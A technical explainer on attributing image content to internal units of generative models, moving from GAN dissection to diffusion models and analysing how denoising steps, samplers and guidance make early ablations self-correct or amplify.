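# Attributing images to units in diffusion models: timestep dependence and self-correction

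## Unit ablation in GANs and what a diffusion model changes

Unit attribution in image generation is the attempt to find which internal variables of a neural network cause a given object, such as a tree or a door, to appear in its images. In the basic experiment, a researcher forces some of the variables to zero, generates the same image again and measures what is missing. Researchers developed this experiment on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce an image in a single pass. Diffusion models, which have since displaced GANs as the leading image generators, start from random noise and run one network many times, removing some of the noise on each run. The experiment is still possible on diffusion models, but its outcome depends on which runs the researcher alters, the starting noise and the rule that leads from one run to the next, because later runs can undo an early change.

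A *unit* is any internal variable that a researcher can set by hand. It may be a channel, a neuron, an attention head or a feature from a learned dictionary, so researchers have to specify which they mean.

### Dissecting a GAN

A GAN has two networks, a generator that turns a random vector into an image and a discriminator that learns to tell generated images from real ones. After training, only the generator is needed to make images. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes GANs as behind the current frontier but still used in industry where the speed of one-step generation matters.

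The standard method for taking a generator apart comes from Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*. Call the random vector z and the image x. Cut the generator at some layer, and let h stand for everything before the cut and f for everything after it. Then

r = h(z) and x = f(r) = f(h(z)).

The feature map r is a stack of small grids of numbers. Each grid is a channel, and "unit" here means one channel. In the Progressive GANs that the study dissected, the fourth layer has 512 units of 8 × 8 numbers each, and the finished image measures 256 × 256 pixels. Everything in the image comes from r, so r must contain the information that there is a tree on the left. Nobody knew whether a few identifiable units carry that information or whether it is spread across all of them.

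The first stage of the method looks for matches. It enlarges a unit's grid to the size of the image and marks the places where the activation exceeds a threshold. A separate segmentation network, which labels every pixel with the object it belongs to, marks the places that show concept c. The score for unit u is the intersection over union of the two masks:

IoU(u, c) = E|M_u ∧ S_c| / E|M_u ∨ S_c|

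Here M_u is the unit's mask, S_c is the segmentation mask and E is an average over random images. The threshold is the one that makes the unit's mask most informative about the segmentation on a separate set of images. One unit in a generator of dining rooms scored 0.34 for tables over a sample of 1,000 images, so the area covered by both the unit's mask and the tables was about a third of the area covered by either. The tables varied in colour and material and appeared from different viewpoints. In that unit's layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables.

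A high score is still only a correlation. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a generator of kitchen images. The peak activation of one window unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the image would contain a large window. But some images had large windows even when the unit was inactive, so other units can presumably make windows too.

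Hence the second stage, which intervenes. Take a set of units U and a set of locations P on the grid. *Ablation* forces the activations of U at P to zero. *Insertion* forces them to a constant k, the mean activation each unit has at places where the output shows the concept. The rest of r stays as it was, and f turns the altered feature map into an image, x_off or x_on. The average causal effect of U on concept c is then

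δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)],

where s_c measures how much of c the segmentation network finds at the locations in question, and the average runs over random vectors z and locations P. To compare rare concepts with common ones, Bau and colleagues divide s_c by its ordinary average. The definition sets "forced on" against "forced off". Neither side of it is the untouched image, and a reader of this literature should watch for the difference, because several of the headline results report only the ablation half: the share of an object's pixels that vanish when the units go to zero.

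Objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so the method needs a way to find a good set. Trying every set of 20 units out of 512 is hopeless, as there are more than 10^35 of them. The study replaces the yes-or-no choice with a vector α that gives each unit a degree of intervention between 0 and 1. Partial ablation multiplies the activation of unit u by (1 − α_u). Partial insertion blends the two values, α_u k_u + (1 − α_u) r_u. Gradient descent then looks for the α that minimises

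−δ(α → c) + λ‖α‖₂,

and the penalty with weight λ pushes towards small sets. The search starts from the IoU scores. It samples random images and locations as it goes, half of them places that already show the concept and half places where full insertion would produce it. At the end the researcher keeps the 20 units with the largest α.

In the best-known result, zeroing more and more tree units in a generator of church exteriors gives images with fewer and smaller trees. In the 2020 paper, ablating the 20 fourth-layer units with the highest IoU for trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels over 10,000 random images. These units came from the matching stage, not from the optimisation. The buildings stayed in place, and where a tree had hidden part of a church, the generator drew the walls and windows behind it.

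A control in the 2018 study suggests that the effect of ablation depends on which units are removed, not only on how many. The control dealt with visual artefacts and used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. Ablating 20 hand-picked artefact units reduced the distance from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it almost unchanged at 43.17.

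The method also has failures. In conference rooms, ablating 20 units was enough to erase most people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only shrank. Insertion depended heavily on the surroundings. Forcing door units on added a door to a building, in a size and style that suited it, but almost never added one to the sky or a tree. Bau and colleagues followed the inserted signal through the later layers. It grew until the twelfth layer, and in the last feature layers it was weaker around trees and sky than around buildings. So even in a GAN, later layers can suppress the effect of an intervention. This does little harm to the measurement because the suppression is part of f, which is the same function in every trial, so the average causal effect includes it.

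The whole method depends on the generator running only once per image. Each unit therefore has exactly one activation at each location, and "the unit is off" can mean only one thing. The part of the generator after the cut is a fixed function that adds no randomness and does not receive the input again, so only z and P remain to average over.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Training a diffusion model involves adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (the *noise level*) to a real image y, then training a network to recover y from the noisy image x with the smallest possible squared error. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) writes the network's estimate of the finished image, the *clean prediction*, as D(x; σ). Many different images could have produced a very noisy x, and the estimate with the least squared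 error is their average. D is therefore a blur close to the mean of the training set at high noise levels, and almost the same as y at low noise levels.

Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise at a high level, 80 in the configuration that Karras and colleagues recommend, and works down a list of levels to zero. One run of the network on this path is a *denoising step*; "early" steps are the noisy ones and "late" steps the nearly clean ones. After each run, a rule called the *sampler* turns the current state and the clean prediction into the next state. The simplest deterministic rule is

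x_next = D + (σ_next/σ)(x − D).

The difference x − D is the estimated noise. The rule keeps the clean prediction and shrinks the noise to fit the next level. When σ goes from 10 to 8, the new state is 20% clean prediction and 80% old state. At the last step σ_next is zero, and the output is D. The rule is a rearrangement of one Euler step on the equation dx/dσ = (x − D)/σ, which Karras and colleagues derive. Euler's method is the most basic way to solve a differential equation numerically.

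Many recent models use flow matching, a variant that trains on straight-line mixtures (1 − t) · noise + t · image and learns the velocity from one end to the other. An Euler step in flow matching has the same form, with 1 − t in place of σ. Heun's method, which Karras and colleagues prefer, moves to the next noise level, runs the network again there and averages the two slopes. An experimenter who hooks into the network will therefore see nearly twice as many runs as there are noise levels.

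A *deterministic* sampler adds no noise during sampling, so for a given prompt the starting noise determines the whole image. A *stochastic* sampler adds fresh noise along the way. In the version by Karras and colleagues, each step adds a little new random noise and then denoises from that higher noise level. An image's *seed* is the full set of random draws used to generate it, including the starting noise and any noise added later. To compare an image with its ablated version, a researcher has to reuse every draw.

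The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) gives a theorem that for every stochastic denoising process there is a deterministic one with the same distribution of states at each time. Two samplers that start from the same noise can still produce different pictures, which matters because an ablation study compares individual pictures. The sampler is also separate from the trained network. *Visual Generation in the New Era* credits this insight to DDIM, a deterministic sampler from 2021 that works with networks trained for an older stochastic procedure and cuts the number of steps by an order of magnitude. A report of an effect in "Stable Diffusion" is therefore incomplete unless it names the sampler.

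### Text, guidance and the units inside the network

Most text-to-image systems run diffusion on a *latent*, a version of the image that an autoencoder has compressed, typically by a factor of eight in height and width. In these systems x and D are latents, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors c, which the denoising network also takes as input.

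The prompt alone usually has too weak a grip on the image. The common remedy is *classifier-free guidance*, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the condition is now and then replaced by an empty token, so that one network learns to denoise both with it and without it. During generation the network runs twice at each step, and the sampler uses an extrapolation from the two results:

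D_guided = (1 + w) D(x; σ, c) − w D(x; σ, ∅).

Ho and Salimans state the formula for noise predictions, but the same weights apply to the clean prediction because it is a linear function of the noise prediction. A larger w gives images that fit the condition better and vary less.

Guidance complicates ablation because every unit is computed in two passes. If an intervention shifts the clean prediction by the same amount d in both passes, the guided prediction shifts by (1 + w)d − wd = d. Intervening only in the prompted pass shifts it by (1 + w)d, and opposite interventions in the two passes shift it by (1 + 2w)d. With w = 4, these shifts are d, 5d and 9d. Real networks will not shift identically in both passes, but results in practice agree with the direction of this arithmetic. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) found that when they added a feature to both passes,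 the two additions counteracted each other, so they added it in the prompted pass and subtracted it in the other.

Two network designs are common. A *U-Net* processes the latent at several resolutions, shrinking it in stages and then enlarging it again. It takes in the text through cross-attention layers, where each image location draws information from the prompt's vectors. A *diffusion transformer* cuts the latent into patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token and passes all the tokens through a stack of attention layers. According to *Redirecting the Flow* (2026), Stable Diffusion 1.x, 2.x and XL are U-Nets, whereas Stable Diffusion 3.x and FLUX are transformers. Newer systems also use transformers; Qwen (2026) describes Qwen-Image-2.0 as one that models text and image tokens jointly. When text and image share the same layers, the prompt no longer enters at a separate place,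 and *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) gives this as the reason many U-Net techniques do not carry over to transformers.

Both designs offer plenty of units to switch. A U-Net has convolutional channels, much as a GAN has. Transformer blocks, which occur in U-Nets as well, contain attention heads and neurons in large numbers: Surkov and colleagues count 51,200 neurons in each of the blocks they study. Many recent studies use none of these and turn to *sparse autoencoder (SAE) features*. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that learns to write each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary,

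activation ≈ s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … , with most of the coefficients s equal to zero.

Each direction f is one feature, which is meant to represent one recognisable visual property. Surkov and colleagues' best dictionaries hold 5,120 features, of which 160 are active at any one location. They turn a feature on by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation, and off by subtracting one. Subtraction is a less exact way to turn something off than zeroing a channel. Where the feature was already inactive, it pushes the activation past zero in the opposite direction, which may never have occurred in training.

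### One unit, many occurrences

In a GAN the path from input to image is z → r → x. In a diffusion model with N steps it is

x₁ → r₁ → D₁ → x₂ → r₂ → D₂ → … → x_N → r_N → D_N,

where r_i is the feature map of one chosen layer at step i. The weights are the same in every pass, so channel 65 at step 3 and channel 65 at step 40 are the same part of the network. Their inputs are not the same. The first works on something close to pure noise, the second on a nearly finished picture, and the network also receives a different noise level. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, accordingly treat what a layer produces as a trajectory of activations, with coarse structure settled early and detail late.

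For an SAE feature, even what counts as the same unit across timesteps depends on how researchers train the dictionary. Yeung and colleagues note that some train a separate dictionary for each step and match the features afterwards, while others use one dictionary for all steps. Work by Surkov and colleagues gives some support to the second approach. They trained dictionaries on single-step generations from a fast distilled model, and these still reconstructed most of the activations over 20 steps of the slower model that the fast one was distilled from.

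In a diffusion model, the instruction "switch the unit off" is incomplete unless it specifies the steps at which to do so. With 50 steps, there are 1,275 different unbroken runs to choose from, not counting selections with gaps or the second pass that guidance adds. Many studies intervene at every step. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of SAE features in diffusion transformers, adds a feature's direction at every denoising step while keeping the prompt and starting noise fixed. It also rescales the addition by the typical size of the activations at each step, because an addition of constant length would be larger relative to the activations at some steps than at others. The insertion constant k of the GAN method has a similar problem, because a mean activation from late steps need not be a normal value for an early one.

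A unit's activations at different steps are also not independent. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a 50-step sampler, Yeung and colleagues recorded one layer at six moments, ten steps apart. A linear prediction from the true activations at one moment explained 67% of the variance in activations at the next. Much of what a unit does at step 30 therefore continues what the layer was doing at step 20, and a high activation at one step is weak evidence that this is the step at which the unit matters.

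Suppose a researcher ablates a channel only at step 10 of 50. The altered pass returns a different clean prediction, the sampler mixes it into x₁₁, and the forty remaining passes of the intact network continue from that altered state. In a GAN, only the rest of a single pass lies downstream of the unit. In a diffusion model, the sampler and every later pass do too, so less computation lies downstream when the ablation comes later. The gradient search for a good set of units would have to backpropagate through all of that computation. If the researcher instead ablates the channel at every step, each ablation after the first acts on a state that earlier ablations have already changed.

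## Why later denoising steps erase or enlarge an early change

Suppose ablating a channel at one denoising step changes the clean prediction from D to D + δ. The simplest deterministic sampler gives the clean prediction a weight of 1 − σ_next/σ in the next state, so the ablation moves that state by (1 − σ_next/σ)δ. The weight is 0.2 for the step from σ = 10 to σ = 8 and 1 for the last step, where the whole change reaches the image. A finer schedule has smaller weights (0.1 for a step from 10 to 9), so ablating a unit at a single step is a weaker intervention in a 100-step sampler than in a 20-step one.

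Many networks predict the noise instead of the clean image. *Q-Drift* (Ryu, Salzmann and Javed, 2026) writes the step in those terms for networks compressed to low numerical precision: an error Δε in the noise prediction moves the next state by (σ_next − σ)Δε. The clean prediction is x − σε, so the two formulas agree. But at σ = 10, a change of 0.1 in the noise prediction corresponds to a change of 1 in the clean prediction. A reported change in the network's output is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says which output and which noise level.

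### How a displacement travels

Call the displacement of the state e. The next pass of the intact network receives x + e instead of x. For small e, its clean prediction moves by about Je, where J is the Jacobian of D, the matrix of its derivatives with respect to x. After that step the displacement is

e_next = [(σ_next/σ) I + (1 − σ_next/σ) J] e,

with I the identity matrix. Multiplying such brackets over all the remaining steps gives the displacement of the finished image. The first term is the part of the old state that the sampler carries over, and the second is the network's response to the change. Along a direction in which J multiplies by less than 1 the displacement shrinks, and along one in which J multiplies by more than 1 it grows. The shrinking is what researchers mean by *self-correction*.

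For an ideal denoiser, which returns the exact average of all the clean images y that could lie behind x, the Jacobian has a simple form:

J = Cov(y | x)/σ².

The covariance measures how much the candidate images differ from one another. A displacement grows in directions where the candidates spread by more than σ and shrinks where they spread by less. Two examples that use a single number in place of an image show both cases.

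### A Gaussian example

Let the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The noisy state then has variance 1 + σ², the ideal clean prediction is D = x/(1 + σ²), and J = 1/(1 + σ²), which is always below 1. Putting D into the equation of the deterministic path gives

dx/dσ = (x − D)/σ = xσ/(1 + σ²),

and the solutions are multiples of √(1 + σ²). A displacement at noise level σ therefore ends up multiplied by 1/√(1 + σ²).

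On the continuous-time stochastic path, the factor is 1/(1 + σ²) if both runs use the same noise draws. *On Forgetting and Stability of Score-based Generative models* (Strasman, Cardoso and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for Gaussian data that includes this factor as a special case. The factor also follows from the fact that an exact stochastic sampler continuing from x draws its result from the clean images that could have produced x, whose average is D. The average final displacement therefore equals the displacement of D, which is e/(1 + σ²). An exact stochastic step also weights the clean prediction differently, by 1 − σ_next²/σ², which is 0.36 for the step from σ = 10 to σ = 8.

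The table shows what is left of a shift of 1 in the clean prediction when the intervention lasts for one step only.

| Step | Next state moves by (deterministic) | Left in the result | Next state moves by (stochastic) | Left in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 → 8 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| 1 → 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 → 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| last step, to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

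In the top row, the change in the result is 0.2/√65 = 0.0248 on the deterministic path and 0.36/65 = 0.0055 on the stochastic one. The *survival ratio* is the change in the result divided by the change in the state just after the intervened step. It is 0.12 on the deterministic path and 0.015 on the stochastic one. At low noise levels, the stochastic sampler leaves more of the shift than the deterministic one because its step weight is larger and little time remains for correction.

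On the deterministic path, the displacement shrinks from 0.2 to 0.025 because all the states contract as they approach the data. Its size relative to their spread doesn't change. At σ = 8 the states of different runs have a standard deviation of 8.06, so a displacement of 0.2 is 0.025 standard deviations. The results have a standard deviation of 1, so the final displacement of 0.025 is also 0.025 standard deviations. On the stochastic path, the displacement does shrink relative to the spread, from 0.045 standard deviations to 0.0055.

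These factors are also accurate only if the sampler takes many small steps after the intervention. If the deterministic sampler goes from noise level 8 to zero in one step, the result moves by only 0.2/65, or 0.003, instead of 0.025.

Now let the intervention shift the clean prediction by 1 at every noise level from 10 down to 0.1, and once more in a last step from 0.1 to 0. A small interval dσ moves the state by dσ/σ, of which the fraction 1/√(1 + σ²) survives. Adding up the intervals gives

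∫ dσ/(σ√(1 + σ²)) = arsinh(10) − arsinh(0.1) ≈ 2.9,

and the last step adds 1, for a total of about 3.9. Noise levels between 10 and 1 supply only 0.8 of this, levels between 1 and 0.1 supply 2.1. The total exceeds 1 because at low noise the clean prediction already contains most of the earlier push, and the intervention adds another on top. In the same calculation the stochastic path ends at 5.6. Self-correction removes a single early change, but it is no protection against a change that recurs at every step. In a one-step generator there is nothing to accumulate or correct, and an output shift of 1 leaves exactly 1.

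### Directions in which the data hardly vary

If the data variance is s² instead of 1, the deterministic factor becomes s/√(s² + σ²) and the stochastic factor becomes s²/(s² + σ²). On the deterministic path, a displacement of 0.2 at σ = 8 shrinks to 0.16 when s = 10, to 0.025 when s = 1, and to 0.0025 when s = 0.1. If the data hardly vary in some direction, an unusual value there is almost certainly noise, and the estimate that minimizes squared error discards it.

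Photographs vary little along many directions. Neighbouring pixels rarely differ at random, for example, so denoising removes speckle that an ablation adds early on. But overall brightness varies widely between photographs. Chen, Jiang and Wang (2026), in *First-Order Stationarity of Reverse Diffusions*, ran a stochastic sampler with the exact denoiser for a set of 28,000 face photographs. They shifted each pixel value in the starting noise towards bright or dark by about a hundredth of the noise's standard deviation. Every output was still close to a training photograph, but almost all were bright after one shift and dark after the other. A pretrained network showed the same bias. So a change too small to notice in any single pixel can survive the entire generation if it lies along a direction in which images vary widely.

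### A two-point example

In the Gaussian example nothing ever grows. For that, the data need separate groups. Let them consist of the two values −1 and +1 in equal proportion. The ideal clean prediction is then

D = tanh(x/σ²),

and its derivative is J = (1 − D²)/σ². Halfway between the points, at x = 0, this is 1/σ². A small displacement there shrinks as long as σ is above 1 and grows once σ is below 1. It is proportional to σ · exp(1/(2σ²)), which has its minimum at σ = 1 and is 2.2 times larger by σ = 0.5.

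The clean prediction always has the same sign as x, so a deterministic run never crosses zero. Runs with a negative state end at −1 and runs with a positive state end at +1. Suppose an intervention at σ = 1 pushes the state from −0.05 to +0.05. The result changes from −1 to +1, so a displacement of 0.1 becomes a change of 2, a survival ratio of 20. If the intervention instead pushes the state from 0.8 to 0.9, the displacement is the same size, but the run ends at +1 with or without the intervention, so the survival ratio is 0.

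An average over runs can hide this completely. If the intervention adds 0.1 to the state of every run at σ = 1, it flips the runs whose state was between −0.1 and 0, about 2.4% of the total. The average change in the result is 0.048, roughly half the amount added, but no single run's result changes by close to 0.048.

Fresh noise makes the effects of the two pushes more similar. On the exact stochastic path, a run at position x when σ = 1 ends at +1 with probability (1 + tanh x)/2. The push from −0.05 to +0.05, which decided the outcome under the deterministic sampler, now raises that probability from 47.5% to 52.5%, so it flips 5% of runs when the noise draws are the same. The push from 0.8 to 0.9, which made no difference to the outcome under the deterministic sampler, raises the probability from 83.2% to 85.8% and flips 2.6% of runs.

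The enlargement also requires several steps. A single deterministic step from σ = 1 to zero turns −0.05 and +0.05 into outputs of about −0.05 and +0.05. These outputs are blurred averages of the two data points, and the ratio of the output difference to the input difference is 1. The outputs separate toward different data points only when the network receives its own slightly tilted prediction again at a lower noise level.

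### Symmetry breaking and critical windows

The change at σ = 1 is an example of symmetry breaking. Above that noise level, the equation x = D has one solution, x = 0, and the clean prediction draws every state towards it. Below it, the equation has three solutions, and the middle one, x = 0, is unstable. At σ = 0.8, the outer two are near −0.88 and +0.88. Raya and Ambrogioni described diffusion models in terms of symmetry breaking in 2023 and worked out the two-point case in full. Biroli and colleagues did the same for two Gaussian clusters in 2024. They also proposed a rule of thumb for real data, that the split happens at about the noise level that obscures the data's principal component, the direction of greatest variance. The data in the two-point example have a standard deviation of 1, so the rule gives σ = 1.

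Li and Chen (2024) proved a more general result in *Critical windows*. They define a critical window as a narrow range of times in which a feature of the final image emerges. They add noise to data and then denoise it. If the data are pictures of brown cats, denoising returns brown cats after a little noise and pictures of anything after a great deal. There may be a range of noise levels in between from which it returns cats of every colour, because the noise has erased the colour but not the cat.

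The theorem gives the two ends of that range. At the lower end, noisy brown cats have become almost indistinguishable from noisy cats in general, and at the upper end, noisy cats begin to overlap with noisy pictures of other things. For Gaussian clusters, the time at the lower end grows with the logarithm of the largest distance between the starting group and the rest of the target group. The time at the upper end grows with the logarithm of the smallest distance from the target group to everything outside it. Because σ grows roughly exponentially with time in the theorem's noising process, groups ten times as far apart separate at about ten times the noise level. If the groups are nested, with the widest gaps between the broadest groups, large distinctions appear before small ones during denoising.

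The result holds for mixtures of strongly log-concave distributions, whose components each have a single, rounded peak. Li and Chen also assume an exact denoiser, continuous time and a stochastic reverse process. It is not known whether photographs or their latents form such a mixture. Li and Chen argue that the distribution near any one image should have roughly this shape, and they support the theory with synthetic data and preliminary experiments on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

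A unit's early effect therefore depends on which image features are still undecided when the researcher changes the unit. Well before the window in which a feature is decided, the push from this change is small compared with the noise. Well after the window, the remaining steps draw the state back into the group it has already joined, unless the push is about as large as the gap between groups. Inside the window, a small push is enough to change the group, but only in runs near the boundary between groups.

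### Theories of contraction and error propagation

Several theoretical papers ask in general whether denoising suppresses errors. They appear to disagree, mostly because they study different samplers and different quantities.

Li and Zeng (2026), in *Mitigating the Contractivity Trap in Diffusion ODEs via Stein Stabilization*, look for conditions under which a deterministic step must bring any two states closer together. In the notation used here, they bound the stretch factor of a first-order step by

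σ_next/σ + (1 − σ_next/σ)L,

where L is the largest factor by which the clean prediction can magnify a difference between two inputs. The bound is below 1 only if L is below 1. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-point example L is 1/σ², so the guarantee lapses at σ = 1, yet the push from 0.8 to 0.9 vanishes all the same. Li and Zeng also estimated the stretch factor in EDM2, a pretrained image model. With six network evaluations it peaked at about 24. With 100 it was still near or above 1 for much of the path, so smaller steps do not make the problem go away. A factor of this kind describes the direction of greatest stretch. It shows that a real sampler can enlarge a change, but the change that a given unit causes may lie in some other direction.

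Chen and colleagues compare entire distributions of states. With an exact denoiser in continuous time, the deterministic path keeps the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a distribution displaced during sampling and the correct one constant to the end. This generalizes the Gaussian example, where the displacement kept its size relative to the spread. On the stochastic path, the KL divergence never rises, and a related measure, which compares the slopes of the two log densities, falls exponentially. The exponential fall requires a condition on the noising process, which ordinary Gaussian noising meets, but no condition on the data.

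That measure is local, however, and an experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that it can miss errors in how samples are divided among clusters. Their data had three clusters, at −20, 0 and 20, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. They started every run near 10, about ten standard deviations from where it should have started. The deterministic sampler ended far outside the data. The stochastic sampler ended inside the clusters, but with weights of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.71, so it corrected the implausible values but not the proportions. Similarly, after an early ablation, later steps may remove all visible damage but still leave the image with a different composition.

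Strasman and colleagues prove a stronger kind of forgetting for the stochastic sampler. In their bound on the final error, an error made at step k of N is multiplied by ᾱ^(N−k), where ᾱ is a constant between 0 and 1, so the earliest errors count least. They assume that the data have a smooth density that falls off at least as fast as a Gaussian far from the centre, and that the derivatives of the log density do not grow too quickly. The data may still form separate clusters. They call their constants conservative, and because ᾱ may be very close to 1, the theorem can hold even for data like the three clusters above, where the wrong weights survived the whole run. The contraction is a property of the exact reverse process. *Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling* (2026) extends the idea to learned samplers with finite steps, provided the learned update pulls distant states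 back towards the centre and grows at most linearly.

Strasman and colleagues also perturbed a pretrained CIFAR-10 model once per run and measured the Fréchet inception distance of 50,000 outputs. It was 13.3 for a perturbation at step 0, 13.1 at step 50, 16.4 at step 80, 153 at step 90 and 304 at step 95. Early errors evidently do little harm to image quality. But the distance compares collections of images, so it doesn't measure whether each image stayed the same. In the two-point example, an intervention that turned each −1 into +1 and each +1 into −1 would leave the collection unchanged.

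Li and van der Schaar (2023), in *On Error Propagation of Diffusion Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They measure the KL divergence between the states a model generates and correctly noised data, and derive that its value after a step is at least the value before the step plus the new error from that step, which would mean that no error ever fades. The derivation makes the strong assumptions that the network's noise predictions follow a standard normal distribution whatever the input, and that the entropy of the states never rises during denoising. But by the chain rule for KL divergence, the value after a step is at most the earlier value plus the new error for every model, so the assumptions can hold only when the two sides are equal.

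Li and van der Schaar's experiments are easier to reconcile with the other results. On CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels, the distance between generated and correctly noised states rose steeply towards the end of sampling. Some of that rise would occur without any amplification, because every step adds an error and because heavy noise hides differences that appear once it is removed. Li and van der Schaar measured the sum of all errors so far, whereas Strasman and colleagues tracked how much of a single error remained. Li and van der Schaar then trained networks with a penalty on the accumulated error. The distance then barely rose during sampling, and the Fréchet inception distance on CIFAR-10 fell from 3.61 to 2.93. So the amount of error that carries forward seems to depend partly on training, and two networks with the same architecture may correct earlier errors to different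 degrees.

### Where trained networks differ from the examples

The toy examples use an ideal denoiser, for which J is a covariance divided by σ². A trained network only approximates this denoiser, and does so best on noisy images like those it saw in training. An ablation can produce a state unlike any of those images. J may be almost anything at such a state, so the correction may fail or overshoot.

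In an image, the directions in which a perturbation survives or vanishes also aren't fixed, because the Jacobian changes with the picture, the noise level and the prompt. A perturbation can shrink for ten steps and then grow once another feature of the image has settled. With thousands of dimensions, a state may also be near several boundaries at once, such as one between a tree and no tree and another between two positions of a door.

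With classifier-free guidance, the Jacobian of the guided prediction is (1 + w)J_c − wJ_∅, where J_c belongs to the pass with the prompt and J_∅ to the pass without it. An ideal denoiser's covariance formula no longer applies to this combined Jacobian. For example, when w = 4 and σ_next/σ = 0.8, a direction with J_c = 0.3 and J_∅ = 0.5 has a guided value of −0.5. The step then multiplies a displacement in that direction by 0.7, whereas the prompted pass alone would multiply it by 0.86. If J_c is 0.5 and J_∅ is 0.3, the guided value is 1.3 and the step multiplies the displacement by 1.06, enlarging it even though either pass alone would have shrunk it.

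Other samplers mix the predictions differently. Ryu and colleagues, for example, run two of their models with a second-order version of DPM-Solver++, which combines each clean prediction with the previous one. A change in a single prediction then enters two updates directly, so the weight 1 − σ_next/σ no longer fully describes its direct effect.

The constant shift of 1 is artificial as well. When a researcher ablates a real unit, δ depends on the current state and on how active the unit would have been. It may be close to zero from the start if other parts of the network compensate within the same pass. Ablating the unit at every step also alters the later passes, so J describes the ablated network, not the intact one. The figure of 3.9 shows that repeated shifts can accumulate, but it is not an estimate for any particular channel.

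Finally, the examples measure change as a distance, while attribution is about concepts. Of two displacements of the same length, one could remove a tree and the other only roughen its bark, and a tree detector would respond only to the removal. None of the theory predicts how much of a unit's effect a particular model retains. In five robotics set-ups, Lakhani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Diversity Windows*, found that the effect of a one-step change ranged from near-total attenuation to amplification.

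## Defining and estimating an effect across steps, seeds and samplers

Researchers therefore have to measure how much of a unit's effect reaches the finished image. The GAN measure carries over, but it needs more terms. For a GAN, Bau and colleagues average over random vectors and locations, and nothing else in the experiment can vary. For a diffusion model, let W be the *intervention window*, the set of denoising steps at which the researcher forces the units U to a chosen value. At all other steps the network computes them as usual. The average causal effect of U on concept c is then

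δ_W(U → c) = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)],

where x_on and x_off are the finished images with U forced on or off throughout W, and the average runs over prompts, seeds and locations. The value also depends on the network, the sampler and its settings, the number and spacing of the steps, and the guidance scale. All of these belong to the definition: a researcher who raises the guidance scale from 5 to 7 is measuring a different effect. A GAN has a single step, a seed that consists of z alone, and no sampler or guidance scale, so for a GAN the formula reduces to the original one.

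Inserting a unit over a window of steps requires a separate "on" value for each step. Measuring only the ablation half of the effect, E[s_c(x)] − E[s_c(x_off)], where x is the untouched image, avoids this. It also takes less compute, because the same untouched images serve as the baseline for every unit and window.

Sometimes U is a rule for picking units. Wu and Summa (*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, 2026) suppress the tokens that receive the most attention, picking them anew for each attention head at each step. After the first intervention, the picks depend on activations that earlier interventions have changed, so the rule may pick different tokens than it would in the baseline run. Such a study measures the effect of the rule, which may differ from the effect of suppressing any fixed set of tokens.

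The size of an effect also depends on which seeds are included. Suppose 40% of seeds give an image with a tree, and an ablation removes half of those trees. The effect is 20 percentage points over all seeds but 50 points over the seeds whose untouched image has a tree. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025) switch the prompt partway through generation, for example from a person to an old person, and record how often the finished image shows the new attribute. They first resample the starting noise so that the original prompt alone does not produce the attribute. Their success rates therefore apply to seeds where the original prompt does not produce the attribute, and an average over all seeds would give a different number.

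### One step, a window or every step

A single-step effect has a window of one step, and an all-step effect has a window that covers the whole run. The single-step effect also includes any effect the ablation has by changing the unit's own activity at later steps. The all-step effect does not, because the unit is ablated at every step.

For this reason, and because concepts are often either present or absent with little in between, single-step effects need not add up to the all-step effect. Suppose a unit pushes towards a tree at each of three steps, contributing 3, 2 and 1 to the finished image. The image shows a tree if the total push reaches a threshold that varies with the seed. The table gives the number of trees lost per image.

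| Share of images | Push needed | Step 1 off | Step 2 off | Step 3 off | Sum of the three | Steps 1 and 2 off | All steps off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A quarter | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A quarter | 5.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In half of the images, any two of the three steps are enough to keep the tree, so no single-step ablation has any effect. In the last quarter, the tree needs all three steps, so each ablation removes it. The average single-step effects happen to sum exactly to the average effect of ablating all three steps, although the effects add up this way in only a quarter of the individual images. The averages don't add up for the window of steps 1 and 2, where the average effect is 1 but the two single-step effects sum to 0.75.

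Adding single-step effects can also give the wrong total when there is no threshold. Suppose the unit is active at step 2 only because it was active at step 1, and at step 3 only because it was active at step 2. Ablating it at step 1 then removes the whole push of 6, ablating it at step 2 removes 3, and ablating it at step 3 removes 1. These effects sum to 10, but ablating the unit at all three steps removes only 6. If a unit instead becomes more active after an earlier ablation, the sum is too small.

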